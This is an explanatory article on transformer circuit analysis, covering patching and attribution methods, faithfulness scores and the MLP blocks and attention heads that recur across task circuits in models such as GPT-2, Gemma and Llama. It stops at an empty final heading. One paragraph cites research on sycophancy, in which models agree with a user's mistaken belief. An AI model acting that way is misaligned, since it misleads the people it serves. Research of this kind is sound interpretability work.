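# Components that appear in nearly every transformer circuit

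## What is a circuit, and how does a component get into one?

Circuit analysis is a way to find which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained models, and is usually applied to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Researchers pick a narrow task, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and look for a small set of parts that accounts for most of the model's performance on it. They call that set and the connections within it a circuit. Some parts appear in the circuits of nearly every task, even tasks that seem unrelated, and how to interpret them depends largely on how a part gets into a circuit.

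### The model as a graph

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced a picture in which this vector is the starting value of a residual stream, a running total kept for each token position. Every later part of the model reads from this total and adds to it.

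The two kinds of component that add to the stream are attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives the current token and each earlier one a weight, with the weights summing to one, then takes the weighted average of what it reads at those positions and adds a transformed version to the stream. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get its output. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the block's neurons. Each layer has a set of heads followed by one MLP block. GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

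After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. Everything in the stream arrived by addition, so the logits split into one term per part, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024):

> logits = (token embedding + sum of head outputs + sum of MLP outputs) × unembedding matrix

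This leaves aside a normalisation step that rescales the total.

The model is also a graph, because each part reads the sum of everything upstream. The nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, and the edges link each node to every node upstream of it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. From here on, "component" means an attention head or an MLP block. Researchers can also divide the model more finely, into single neurons or into features that a second network has learned to pick out. The size of the unit is called the granularity of the circuit.

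### One task, two prompts

The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model gets a prompt like this:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The right continuation is "Mary", the name that the second clause does not repeat. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The task is still used, partly because it is convenient. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a 2026 audit of GPT-2 small, uses it because the answer is a single token and the prompts vary in controlled ways.

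A second prompt goes with the first:

> When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to

Now the answer is "John". The first prompt is the clean input and the second is the corrupted input. The change between them is minimal and keeps the grammar the same, but it changes the right answer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), which compares circuits across six tasks, also swaps the roles of the two names so that the answer flips. Hanna and colleagues instead replace the second "John" with a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely, and Wang and colleagues use three unrelated names. The choice of corruption affects the scores, because the scoring methods below all use the difference between the two runs.

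### Necessary, sufficient, faithful

A circuit is a small subgraph of a model's components and connections that researchers believe is causally responsible for a behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for IOI has 26 attention heads. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where a last group, the name mover heads, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. A component can only be included in a circuit if researchers test it. The IOI circuit has no MLP blocks, and could not have included any, because the team left them running normally in all the experiments used to build it.

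Researchers check a circuit by ablating components, which means replacing their output with something uninformative. The crudest replacement is zero, which can break a model in ways that have little to do with the task because later components may rely on the average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeroing and switched to the component's average output over their three-name prompts. Averaging removes what varies between prompts, such as which name a head is passing on, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it is passing on a name. Researchers can also use the component's output on a corrupted input.

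A circuit is *necessary* if ablating it ruins the behaviour. Removing any large piece of a network does some damage, so Li and Subramani compare ablating the circuit with ablating a random set of components of the same size and with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. If a model scores 100% on a task, 20% without the circuit and 70% without the random set, the circuit's necessity is 0.5.

A circuit is *sufficient* if it can produce the behaviour by itself, with everything else ablated. Faithfulness puts a number on this. The analyst runs the model on clean inputs but feeds in corrupted activations along every edge outside the circuit, then computes

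> faithfulness = (C − B) / (M − B)

where M is the whole model's score on clean inputs, B its score on corrupted inputs, and C the score with only the circuit intact. A value of 1 means that the circuit accounts for all of the behaviour. Suppose M is a logit difference of 3.5 and C is 2.8. With the names swapped, B is about −3.5 and faithfulness comes to 0.9. With a third name B is about 0, and the same 2.8 comes to 0.8. The 26-head circuit reaches 87% by a plainer count, which divides C by M and subtracts no baseline.

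A circuit can be highly faithful and still be missing components. If a model has two identical routes to the answer, either one is sufficient, and an analyst who finds one may stop there. Wang and colleagues found similar redundancy in IOI. When they knocked out all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

### Scoring the components

Which components go into the circuit? The direct method is activation patching:

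1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save every component's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, but overwrite one component's output with the saved one.
3. Let the rest of the network compute from there, and see how far the logit difference has moved.

Patching a name mover head in this way makes its output favour "John", which lowers the logit difference, while patching a head that has no part in the task barely changes the logit difference. However, step 2 needs a separate run for each component, or for each of the 32,491 edges, and larger models have more edges and slower runs.

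Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can give the slope of the answer metric with respect to every component's output at once. Multiply the slope by the distance the output would move, and the result approximates the effect of the patch:

> score = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Here a is the component's activation on the clean prompt, a′ is its activation on the corrupted prompt, and L is the answer metric. The slope is taken on the clean prompt. L can be the logit difference or, as in Li and Subramani's experiments, the log-probability of the right answer. Activations are vectors, so the product is a dot product, summed over token positions. A negative score means that corrupting the component would lower L. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023)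 applied the estimate to edges, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge, the slope is taken at the input of the receiving component. Scoring the entire graph takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Averaged over their tasks, EAP recovered known circuits better than the slower search procedures they tested.

The score is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. A component that produces the same output on both prompts scores zero, even if the model can't work without it. Recurring components must therefore produce different outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts.

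The other factor, the slope, causes more trouble. A straight-line estimate fails where the metric is flat at the clean prompt but would change a lot over the full distance. Take a one-number activation that moves by 3 when the prompt is corrupted, with a slope of −0.02 at the clean end. EAP scores it −0.06, near enough nothing. Hanna and colleagues borrowed a remedy called integrated gradients, and the combination goes by EAP-IG. It blends the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, takes the slope at each blend, and averages:

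> score = (a′ − a) · (1/m) Σ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂a, for k = 1 to m

where z and z′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts and m is the number of steps, usually 5. If the five slopes in the example are −0.9, −0.6, −0.35, −0.13 and −0.02, their average is −0.4 and the score becomes −1.2.

In tests on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG did much better than EAP on some tasks. For subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" → "are"), EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, but EAP-IG's were not. On every task, EAP-IG's scores correlated with real patching scores at above 0.8. They are still estimates, though, and on IOI, with logit difference as the metric, the circuits from both EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching soon passed 0.8. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order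 correction to the estimate.

### From scores to a circuit

Scores only rank components. Somebody still has to draw a line, and there are two common ways of drawing it.

One way to choose a circuit's components is a top-K cut. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani keep the highest-scoring K% of components, with K from 1 to 30. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 234 components, a 10% cut keeps 24. The examples do not all yield the same 24, so in the main results the task's circuit consists of the components that made the cut in at least half of the examples.

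The other way is to set a faithfulness target. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) does this for ten tasks. It ranks edges by the absolute value of their scores and takes the shortest top-n list that recovers at least 85% of the model's performance. Using absolute values lets the circuit include components that push against the right answer, which are also part of the mechanism. With this method, circuit size varies with the task. On average over five models, subject–verb agreement needed 0.71% of the edges and a question about the colours of objects needed 3.00%.

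A top-K cut keeps the same number of components for every example, whether the task depends on six or sixty. Once the few that matter most are included, the remaining places go to the components with the next highest scores. If the same components tend to score fairly high on any prompt, they will fill those places in task after task. A faithfulness target doesn't require a fixed number of components, but the resulting circuits differ in size, which makes them harder to compare.

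### Counting what recurs

Researchers usually measure how similar two circuits are with the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of units the two share divided by the number that appear in either. If the IOI circuit had five components and the circuit for addition had four, with three in common, there would be six different components in all and the index would be 3/6, or 0.5. The index ranges from 0 for circuits that share nothing to 1 for identical circuits. Two random picks of 10% of a model's components would score about 0.05, which provides a baseline for judging whether a score is high. Differences in size also lower the index, so a circuit of 10 components that lies wholly inside a circuit of 40 scores only 0.25.

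The Jaccard index compares two circuits. For a single component, the corresponding measure is its *inclusion frequency*, the share of the examined task circuits that contain it. Li and Subramani's tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about coloured objects, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions. A component in all six circuits has an inclusion frequency of 1, and one in two circuits has 0.33. How informative this measure is depends on the choice of tasks. A component that appears only in the circuits for the two science sets, which come from the same benchmark, gets the same 0.33 as one that appears only in those for addition and IOI, though the second case is much more surprising.

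A *generic component* is one that appears in the circuits of nearly all the tasks examined, including unrelated ones. The definition depends only on how often the component appears. It may be included because it does something every task needs, because it does different things for different tasks, or because of how the scoring works. The *shared core* of a group of circuits is the set of components common to all of them, whatever the reason.

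When the circuits for two tasks share many components, researchers have often concluded that the model solves both tasks in the same way. Li and Subramani object that components needed for every task would be shared anyway. If the circuits for IOI and addition have ten components in common, those ten may carry out an operation that these two tasks require and most others do not, or the model may use them on any prompt. The Jaccard index between the two circuits would be the same in either case.

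## Which components turn up in nearly every circuit?

The components that turn up in nearly every circuit are mostly MLP blocks, according to the two studies that have counted. Li and Subramani compared the circuits of six tasks, and Hanna and colleagues (2025) compared those of ten. Both found that the components shared by a model's circuits included many MLP blocks and few attention heads. However, the two studies used different rules to decide which components belonged in a circuit, and those rules affect how surprising the result is.

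### Six tasks and a fixed number of places

Li and Subramani studied five models: base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, plus Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. They scored components with EAP-IG and, in the main results, kept the top 10%. The models mostly used the same components for different examples of a task. For the median combination of model and task, 89% of a single example's circuit also belonged to the task circuit.

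Circuits for different tasks also overlapped. Their Jaccard index, averaged over models and pairs of tasks, was 0.56, against about 0.05 for components picked at random, but it differed greatly between models. The last column of the table gives the number of components that an average pair of circuits shares, out of all those in either circuit.

| Model | Components | MLP blocks as share of model | MLP blocks as share of circuits | Shared by an average pair |
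|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 234 | 11% | 93.5% | 20 of 26 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 234 | 11% | 98.5% | 20 of 25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 700 | 4% | 34% | 30 of 87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 700 | 4% | 37% | 33 of 86 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,188 | 3% | 33% | 59 of 137 |

MLP blocks make up a far larger share of the components in the circuits than in the models. Part of this difference may come from how researchers divide the model, because a block is a much bigger unit than a head. Each MLP block in Llama 3.2 3B has 8,192 neurons, and a single attribution score covers all of them.

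In the Gemma models, a high overlap is almost guaranteed. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit made of the top 10% of components has room for 24. If MLP blocks outscore heads on every task, they fill all 24 places, and any two circuits share at least 22 of the 26 blocks. That gives an index of at least 0.85 whatever the tasks are. The circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were in fact identical, though the two Gemma models get every IOI prompt right and only 64% and 57% of the true-or-false logic problems, where guessing would get about half. Since the models have mastered one task and can barely do the other, we can learn very little from the match about how they do either.

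Li and Subramani also tried wider cuts. At 20%, circuits in Gemma 2 2B include all the MLP blocks, and attention heads fill the remaining places. The average pair of circuits then shares 31 components out of 53, and the index drops from about 0.76 to 0.58.

### The seventeen components in Llama 3.2 3B

Llama 3.2 3B is a better test because its 10% cut keeps 70 components, of which at most 28 can be MLP blocks. Li and Subramani found 17 components common to all six of its task circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads.

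The circuits for all six tasks share 14 MLP blocks, whereas about three would be shared if each task's blocks were chosen at random. The addition circuit contains all 28 blocks, while those for Boolean logic and the harder science questions contain about 16 each. At most about 16 blocks could therefore be shared, so even the tasks that use the fewest blocks use nearly the same ones.

By contrast, only three heads are in all six circuits, even though heads make up about two thirds of an average circuit and each of the six has between 29 and 46 of them. If each circuit's heads were drawn at random, the six would almost never share even one, so those three need explaining. Still, about nine in ten of the heads in each circuit are missing from at least one of the others.

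Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks do general-purpose jobs like storing knowledge, turning tokens into a usable representation and adjusting information about position, but they don't test this and leave the 14 blocks for future work. They studied the three heads, L4H10, L9H21 and L15H18 (labeled by layer and head number). They ran 16 prompts from each task and recorded where each head attends from the last position, where the model starts its answer. Then they added up the attention to tokens with the same role in the prompt and averaged over the tasks.

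L4H10 gives 0.762 of its attention to the beginning-of-text token, a marker that comes before every prompt, and 0.096 to the body of the prompt. Li and Subramani report the ratio between the two as 7.9. The gap per token is much wider, because the 0.096 is the total for all the tokens in the body. An *attention sink* is a token that draws this much attention while carrying little content. A *sink head* is a head that sends most of its attention to a sink on most inputs.

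Sink heads, which attend mainly to the first token, make up 43% to 78% of all heads in models of around a billion parameters, according to *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026). If the rate in Llama 3.2 3B is similar, three heads picked at random would typically include one or two sinks. L4H10, the only sink among the three heads here, is therefore evidence that a sink head can be generic, but not that sink heads are more likely to be generic than other heads.

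The other two heads attend more to the prompt itself. L15H18 puts 0.737 of its attention on the body, a larger share than 99.9% of the model's heads. Much of this goes to the tokens the task depends on: 34% to the digits in addition, 47% to the true and false values in Boolean logic, and 47% to the names in IOI. L9H21 attends almost equally to the beginning-of-text token (0.420) and the body (0.389). Within the body, it favours the answer labels in the three multiple-choice tasks.

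A head that picks up whatever the current prompt is about would be useful for almost any task, which may be why L15H18 recurs. However, attention weights only show where a head reads, and the model could use that information differently from task to task. The sample is also small, with 16 prompts per task, measured from one position.

### Ten tasks and a faithfulness target

Hanna and colleagues had a different question. Some neuroscientists argue that the human brain handles language in a network separate from the regions it uses for reasoning, and the team wanted to know whether language models have a similar division. Five of their tasks concern the form of language:

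- making a verb agree with its subject
- matching a pronoun to a gendered noun
- choosing between "never" and "ever"
- naming a category ("Roses are a type of" → "flower")
- giving the singular or plural of a made-up noun ("one trult", "two trults")

The other five concern its use: IOI, remembering which object is in which box, reporting an object's colour, giving a year later than a stated one, and recalling a country's capital. The models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B, a 7B Qwen model and Gemma 2 2B, all without instruction tuning.

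The team used 500 examples per task and built edge circuits that met the 85% faithfulness target. The circuits overlapped little, with a median overlap index of 0.11 between pairs of tasks. One of the few high values, 0.43, was for two nearly identical tasks, naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital. Two extra tasks without ordinary language, arithmetic and repeating a random token, gave similarly low figures.

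The intersection of all the circuits contained every MLP block in the model, and almost all the shared edges ran between MLP blocks.

The shared edges began and ended at all depths of the model. Earlier research had suggested that the common part could instead be an input stage near the start, because early layers help to assemble word fragments into words and fit them to their context, which any task would need. Hanna and colleagues describe an "MLP backbone" that runs the length of the model, and say that the role of MLP blocks in general is contested. Different studies have found that these blocks assemble words, store facts and do work specific to one task.

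The bar for this result is low, because a block counts as part of an edge circuit if even one of its edges is included. Llama 3 8B has about 1.6 million edges by the counting rule that gives GPT-2 small 32,491. The smallest circuits averaged 0.71% of a model's edges, which in Llama 3 8B would be more than 11,000 edges spread over 32 MLP blocks and 1,024 heads. With that many edges, it isn't very surprising that each block gets at least one.

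Almost all the edges that the circuits share run from one MLP block to another. This pattern is harder to dismiss because Llama 3 8B has only 496 possible edges of this type, or 0.03% of the total, so the circuits for different tasks must include them very consistently.

The size of the backbone is less clear. Hanna and colleagues report that excluding the shared network cut every circuit to half its size or less but lowered the median index only from 0.11 to 0.10. These figures are hard to reconcile if the network consists only of edges found in every circuit, because any two circuits would then share at least half their edges and have an index of at least a third. The team probably excluded something broader, perhaps all the edges that touch an MLP block.

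### Where the counts differ, and what they leave out

The studies agree that MLP blocks recur across circuits but disagree on how many do. In Llama 3.2 3B, half of the MLP blocks are in every circuit, while Hanna and colleagues find that all of them are in every circuit in each of their models. The rules for including a block explain much of this difference. Under a top-10% cutoff, a block has to rank above hundreds of attention heads, but in an edge circuit it needs only one high-scoring edge.

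The rules explain less of the gap between an average overlap of 0.56 and a median of 0.11. Some of it comes from the units, since two tasks can use the same block through different edges. But Hanna and colleagues also built circuits from whole components, and most pairs of these circuits also overlapped little, even though the circuits contained about a quarter of the model. The studies also differ in their tasks, how they corrupt some prompts, and whether a component must score well on many separate examples. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so the rest of the gap has no settled explanation.

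The agreement on MLP blocks is also less independent than it looks, because both teams scored with EAP-IG, included Gemma 2 2B, and used IOI and a task about coloured objects. When Li and Subramani switched to another scoring method, the overlap between tasks fell.

Every prompt in both task sets calls for a short answer, usually a single token. Neither set includes tasks in which the model writes at length or works through several steps, a gap Li and Subramani acknowledge in theirs. Hanna and colleagues also left out social reasoning because models do poorly at it. These omissions could distort the counts. A component that keeps a long text coherent might be active in most everyday use and still never appear in these circuits. A component that helps deliver a short answer at the end of a prompt, as L15H18 may, would appear in all of them because every task asks for one.

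The models are also small. Li and Subramani study models with up to 4 billion parameters. Hanna and colleagues go up to 8 billion, which they describe as the largest size their methods can handle given memory and computing constraints.

### Larger models and longer tasks

Some other studies go further, but only for attention heads. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on tasks that include multi-step maths problems and writing code. They set random subsets of heads to zero, measured accuracy each time, and used regression to estimate how much each head contributed to the drop in accuracy.

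Most of the heads that Bair and colleagues looked for each matter to only one capability. But they also found "universal heads", whose removal harms many capabilities. They suggest that these heads carry out core computations for language in general.

Zeroing may instead break the model in ways that have little to do with any task, which would also damage many capabilities at once. It also detects different components from attribution, which misses heads that the model relies on but whose output is the same on both prompts. A universal head therefore may not appear in many circuits.

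In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied twelve models with up to 72 billion parameters, ranking heads by how much their output differs between two kinds of prompt, such as true and false statements. Depending on the model, 40% to 87% of the top heads for judging false statements were also top heads for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. The median was 67%.

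Those two tasks are closely related, so the controls are better evidence about generic heads. Contrasts based on sentiment or topic, which are unrelated to whether a statement is correct, still shared heads at four to seven times the chance rate. That is only a handful of heads, because Pandey set the length of the lists so that about one head would be shared by chance. The controls suggest that some heads rank highly for unrelated tasks under a scoring method other than EAP-IG, but Pandey doesn't identify them.

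*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies prompts with a few solved examples before the question, in models including Yi-34B. It distinguishes heads that help the model recognise which task the examples show from heads that help it learn how inputs map to answers. The recognition heads were largely the same across datasets, as were the induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. The learning heads varied substantially between datasets.

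In the Llama models, removing the top 3% of recognition heads, chosen on one set of film reviews, brought accuracy on three other datasets close to zero. But these are all classification datasets in the same prompt format, so the recurring heads may be specific to that format and not used in language modelling generally.

None of these three studies ranks MLP blocks, which leaves the MLP backbone untested above 8 billion parameters. The recurring components reported so far are these:

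| Kind of component | Where found | How often | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP blocks, selected as whole components | Li and Subramani: Llama 3.2 3B | 14 of 28 blocks in all six task circuits | Storing knowledge, representing tokens, adjusting position; untested |
| MLP blocks, selected through their edges | Hanna and colleagues: five models of 2B to 8B, at all depths | Every block in every task circuit | A backbone running through the model; exact role contested |
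| Sink head L4H10 | Li and Subramani: Llama 3.2 3B | All six task circuits | Attends mainly to the beginning-of-text token |
| Heads L9H21 and L15H18 | Li and Subramani: Llama 3.2 3B | All six task circuits | Attend to task-relevant tokens such as digits, names and answer labels |
| Universal heads | Bair and colleagues: tests on Llama and Qwen models | Removal harms many capabilities; not a count of circuits | Core computations for language in general |
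| Task-recognition and induction heads | *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*: Llama, Qwen and Yi models | Largely the same across classification datasets | Recognising the task from examples; continuing earlier patterns |

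## How far does the discovery method decide which components recur?

A component with the same output on the clean and corrupted prompts gets an attribution score of zero, however much the model depends on it. Ablation can give the same component a score far from zero.

### What a contrast cancels

Suppose that on the IOI prompts only three tokens compete to come next: "Mary", "John" and "the". Component T responds to the sentence template and adds 6 to the logits of both names on every prompt. Component N adds 3 to whichever name the second clause doesn't repeat. The rest of the model gives "the" a logit of 4. On the clean prompt, where John gives the drink, the logits come out like this:

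| Intervention | Mary | John | the | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 6 | 4 | Mary |
| Patch N with its corrupted output | 6 | 9 | 4 | John |
| Patch T with its corrupted output | 9 | 6 | 4 | Mary |
| Set N to zero | 6 | 6 | 4 | Mary or John |
| Set T to zero | 3 | 0 | 4 | the |

Patching N changes the logit difference from 3 to −3. Patching T does nothing because the saved output is identical to the one it replaces, so any score that has a′ − a as a factor is also zero. But removing T stops the model from ever answering with a name, whereas the model still has an even chance of picking the right name after N is removed.

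Even zero ablation reveals T only under some metrics. Setting T to zero leaves the logit difference at 3, because T raised both names' logits equally. Li and Subramani measure accuracy by the model's top token, which detects T's removal. Mean ablation misses T under any metric if the average is taken over prompts with the same template, because T's output is the same on all of them and replacing it with the average changes nothing.

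Real components rarely have exactly the same output on two prompts, but they do at the start of the two IOI prompts. These prompts are identical up to "store", and attention heads only use the current and earlier tokens, so every component's outputs cancel exactly up to that point. Anything the model does there, such as recognising "Mary" and "John" as names, adds nothing to a score.

### Generic heads without a contrast

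A method that needs no second prompt should be able to pick up constant components. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, built one. It starts from the final vector at the last position and works backwards. Each vector in the residual stream is a sum of incoming vectors, and the method rates each of these by how close it is to the sum:

> proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

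> importance of z = proximity(z, y) / total proximity of all the incoming vectors

Here y is the sum, z is one incoming vector, and ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If the incoming vectors are (3, 1) and (1, 1), their sum is (4, 2) and their proximities are 4 and 2, so their importances are two thirds and one third. The method keeps the connections whose importance is above a threshold and repeats the step at the nodes they lead to, using only one forward pass in total.

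Ferrando and Voita applied this to IOI in GPT-2 small and counted how often each head appeared in the routes. Wang and colleagues had already found most of these heads. Several others were active on nearly every prompt but were not in the earlier circuit. These generic heads disappeared from the results when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the frequencies for contrasting prompts with three different names.

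The result supports the argument about constant components, but it judges a head's importance by proximity, which measures how much of the running total the head supplies rather than how much it affects the answer. A head could write a large vector that no later component uses and still appear in every route.

### Contrast years "01" and "00"

Ferrando and Voita's second test uses a task from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). The model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should favour endings above 32. Hanna et al. corrupted the prompt by changing the start year to 1701. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, which produces many wrong answers and makes its role easy to see. Their circuit of seven attention heads and the last four MLP blocks kept 89.5% of the model's performance when everything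 else ran on the 1701 prompts.

Ferrando and Voita found that the heads important on the original prompts were just as important when the start year ended in "01". The greater-than heads became less important when it ended in "00". They reason that "01" still calls for a comparison, because "00" would be a wrong answer. They conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on which contrast a researcher chooses.

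The two studies conflict less than this suggests. According to Hanna and colleagues, the heads in the greater-than circuit copy the start year to the end of the sentence. Such a head is equally active on "32" and "01", but its output differs. Subtracting activation frequencies therefore removes the head, while patching detects it by swapping its output.

The "00" contrast also has a tokenization problem. GPT-2 normally splits "1732" into "17" and "32" but treats "1700" as one token. A "00" prompt therefore has either a different number of tokens or a token pair that never occurs in normal text, and either difference could change which heads are active.

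### Why minimal pairs leave a shared core

The IOI result might suggest that a good contrast clears generic components out of a circuit. Li and Subramani's experiments show otherwise. They used closely matched prompts for every task and still found 17 components common to all six circuits in Llama 3.2 3B:

- For addition, the corrupted prompt is another problem in the same format.
- For Boolean logic, it changes one element of the expression so that the truth value flips.
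- For IOI, it swaps the roles of the names.
- For the three multiple-choice tasks, it reorders the answer options so that the correct label changes.

These contrasts cancel constant support, like component T, but not components that carry whatever the researcher changed. An MLP block transforms the residual stream at its position, so its output changes when a digit, a name or a truth value changes. If later components use that output, the block gets a nonzero score on every task. Zhang and Nanda (2023) note in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the first MLP block in GPT-2 strongly affects the output regardless of the task, before setting it aside.

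The choice of contrasting prompts can also hide components that are central to the task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of contrasting "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden but misses any that represent "the answer is a country", which is true for both prompts. The science questions have the same limitation because both prompts ask the same question, so anything the model computes before it reaches the options scores zero, possibly including the relevant science. The prompts differ in the position of the right option, as they do in the coloured-objects task. Some of the overlap between the three multiple-choice circuits may therefore come from using the same kind of corruption.

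Two studies have varied the contrast while keeping the task fixed. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studied repeat detection in ESM-3, a protein model. A shared core of components appeared under every contrast, and the choice of contrast mainly affected how many components a circuit needed to be faithful. *CircuitSteer* (2026), which builds circuits from learned features in Gemma 2 2B, found much larger changes. On one task, the edges found with the original contrast and those found with ordinary web text had an overlap of 0.07, though the steering vectors computed from them were similar. On a sycophancy task with multiple-choice prompts, discovery failed altogether when the contrasts were in another format. The core may have changed less in ESM-3 because its circuits consist of larger units, or because the contrasts there were more alike.

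### Choosing what to trace

Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to decide what a corruption should change before they interpret the result. For IOI they distinguish several cases, including these:

| Change to the prompt | What patching traces |
|---|---|
| Repeat the other name in the second clause | The value and position of the indirect object |
| Exchange the two names everywhere | Its value, with the position fixed |
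| Replace a name so that none is repeated | Features of the IOI setting, such as the repetition itself |
| Change all the names | All the relevant components |

A head that detects only that some name has occurred before gives the same output when the changed prompt repeats the other name, so it scores zero, but it gets a nonzero score when the changed prompt uses three different names. The choice of prompt can therefore put the same head in the IOI circuit or leave it out, even though the model is the same. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for exploring what each component tracks, and a wide range of changes for confirming a finished circuit.

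The direction of the patch also matters. *Noising* puts corrupted activations into a clean run to find what breaks the behaviour, while *denoising* puts clean activations into a corrupted run to find what restores it. Suppose the answer requires both an MLP block that processes names and a head that copies them. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back, so only noising finds both. If two heads are redundant, only denoising finds both, because restoring either one is enough and corrupting only one has no effect. Noising probably favours general-purpose components, because they often work in series with task-specific ones.

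Zhang and Nanda compared replacing a token with a similar one against adding random noise to its embedding. On IOI, with the probability of the right answer as the metric, token replacement found one of the three name mover heads and neither of the two heads that detect duplicates. Noise found no name movers and one duplicate detector. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, the peak effect of the MLP blocks was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

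They recommend token replacement because noise can put the model in states it never normally enters. They also recommend logit difference as the metric, partly because it can detect components that push against the right answer. But as the worked example shows, logit difference hides any component that raises both candidate answers equally, which is a drawback for studying generic components.

Recent work keeps most of this advice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeats the warning that different corruptions can yield different circuits from the same model and task. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, builds in part of the guidance. It uses pairs with different answers to discover circuits and pairs with the same answer to test whether a circuit survives superficial changes. It warns users who try to discover a circuit with pairs that have the same answer.

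### A second scoring method

Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with relevance patching (RelP). Like EAP-IG, RelP uses the difference in activations, so a component with constant output still scores zero. It changes only the slope, which they calculate at the corrupted prompt (corresponding to denoising) through a modified copy of the model that treats attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants. Any disagreement between the two methods therefore comes from the slopes.

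The two sets of scores agree only weakly, with a mean rank correlation of 0.36 across components. The methods' circuits for the same task overlap by an average of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlap by an average of 0.56. On these averages, changing the scoring method alters a circuit more than changing the task does.

Much of that contrast comes from the Gemma models. The table shows how many components an average pair of task circuits shares, out of all the components in either circuit, with a 10% cut.

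| Model | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 of 26 | 10 of 29 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 20 of 25 | 11 of 30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30 of 87 | 28 of 77 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 33 of 86 | 30 of 76 |
| Qwen3 4B | 59 of 137 | 44 of 127 |

MLP blocks make up nearly all of the Gemma circuits under EAP-IG. Under RelP, they make up 19% to 61% of a Gemma 2 2B circuit, depending on the task, and most of the extra overlap between tasks disappears. In the Llama models, circuits for different tasks overlap about as much under either method. MLP blocks are still heavily over-represented in the RelP circuits for Llama 3.2 3B, where they are 4% of the model's components but 18% to 53% of each circuit.

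MLP blocks therefore still tend to recur when the method changes, but they no longer dominate almost completely in Gemma. Whether the same individual components recur is less certain. Li and Subramani list the 17 shared components of Llama 3.2 3B only for EAP-IG. In the two Llama models, the methods' circuits for the same task overlap by only 0.15 to 0.45, so some of the 17 might not appear in the RelP circuits.

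Ablation seems to favour EAP-IG, whose circuits have an average necessity of 0.56, compared with 0.11 for RelP. Removing a RelP circuit does little more damage than removing a random set. In the Gemma models, though, the test overstates how necessary EAP-IG circuits are. Each control set should contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, drawn from outside it, but EAP-IG circuits include most of the 26 blocks and leave too few for a matching control, so the control does less damage than it should. A method that picks components needed for every task will also score well, because necessity doesn't require a component to be specific to the task being tested.

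### Zero against mean ablation

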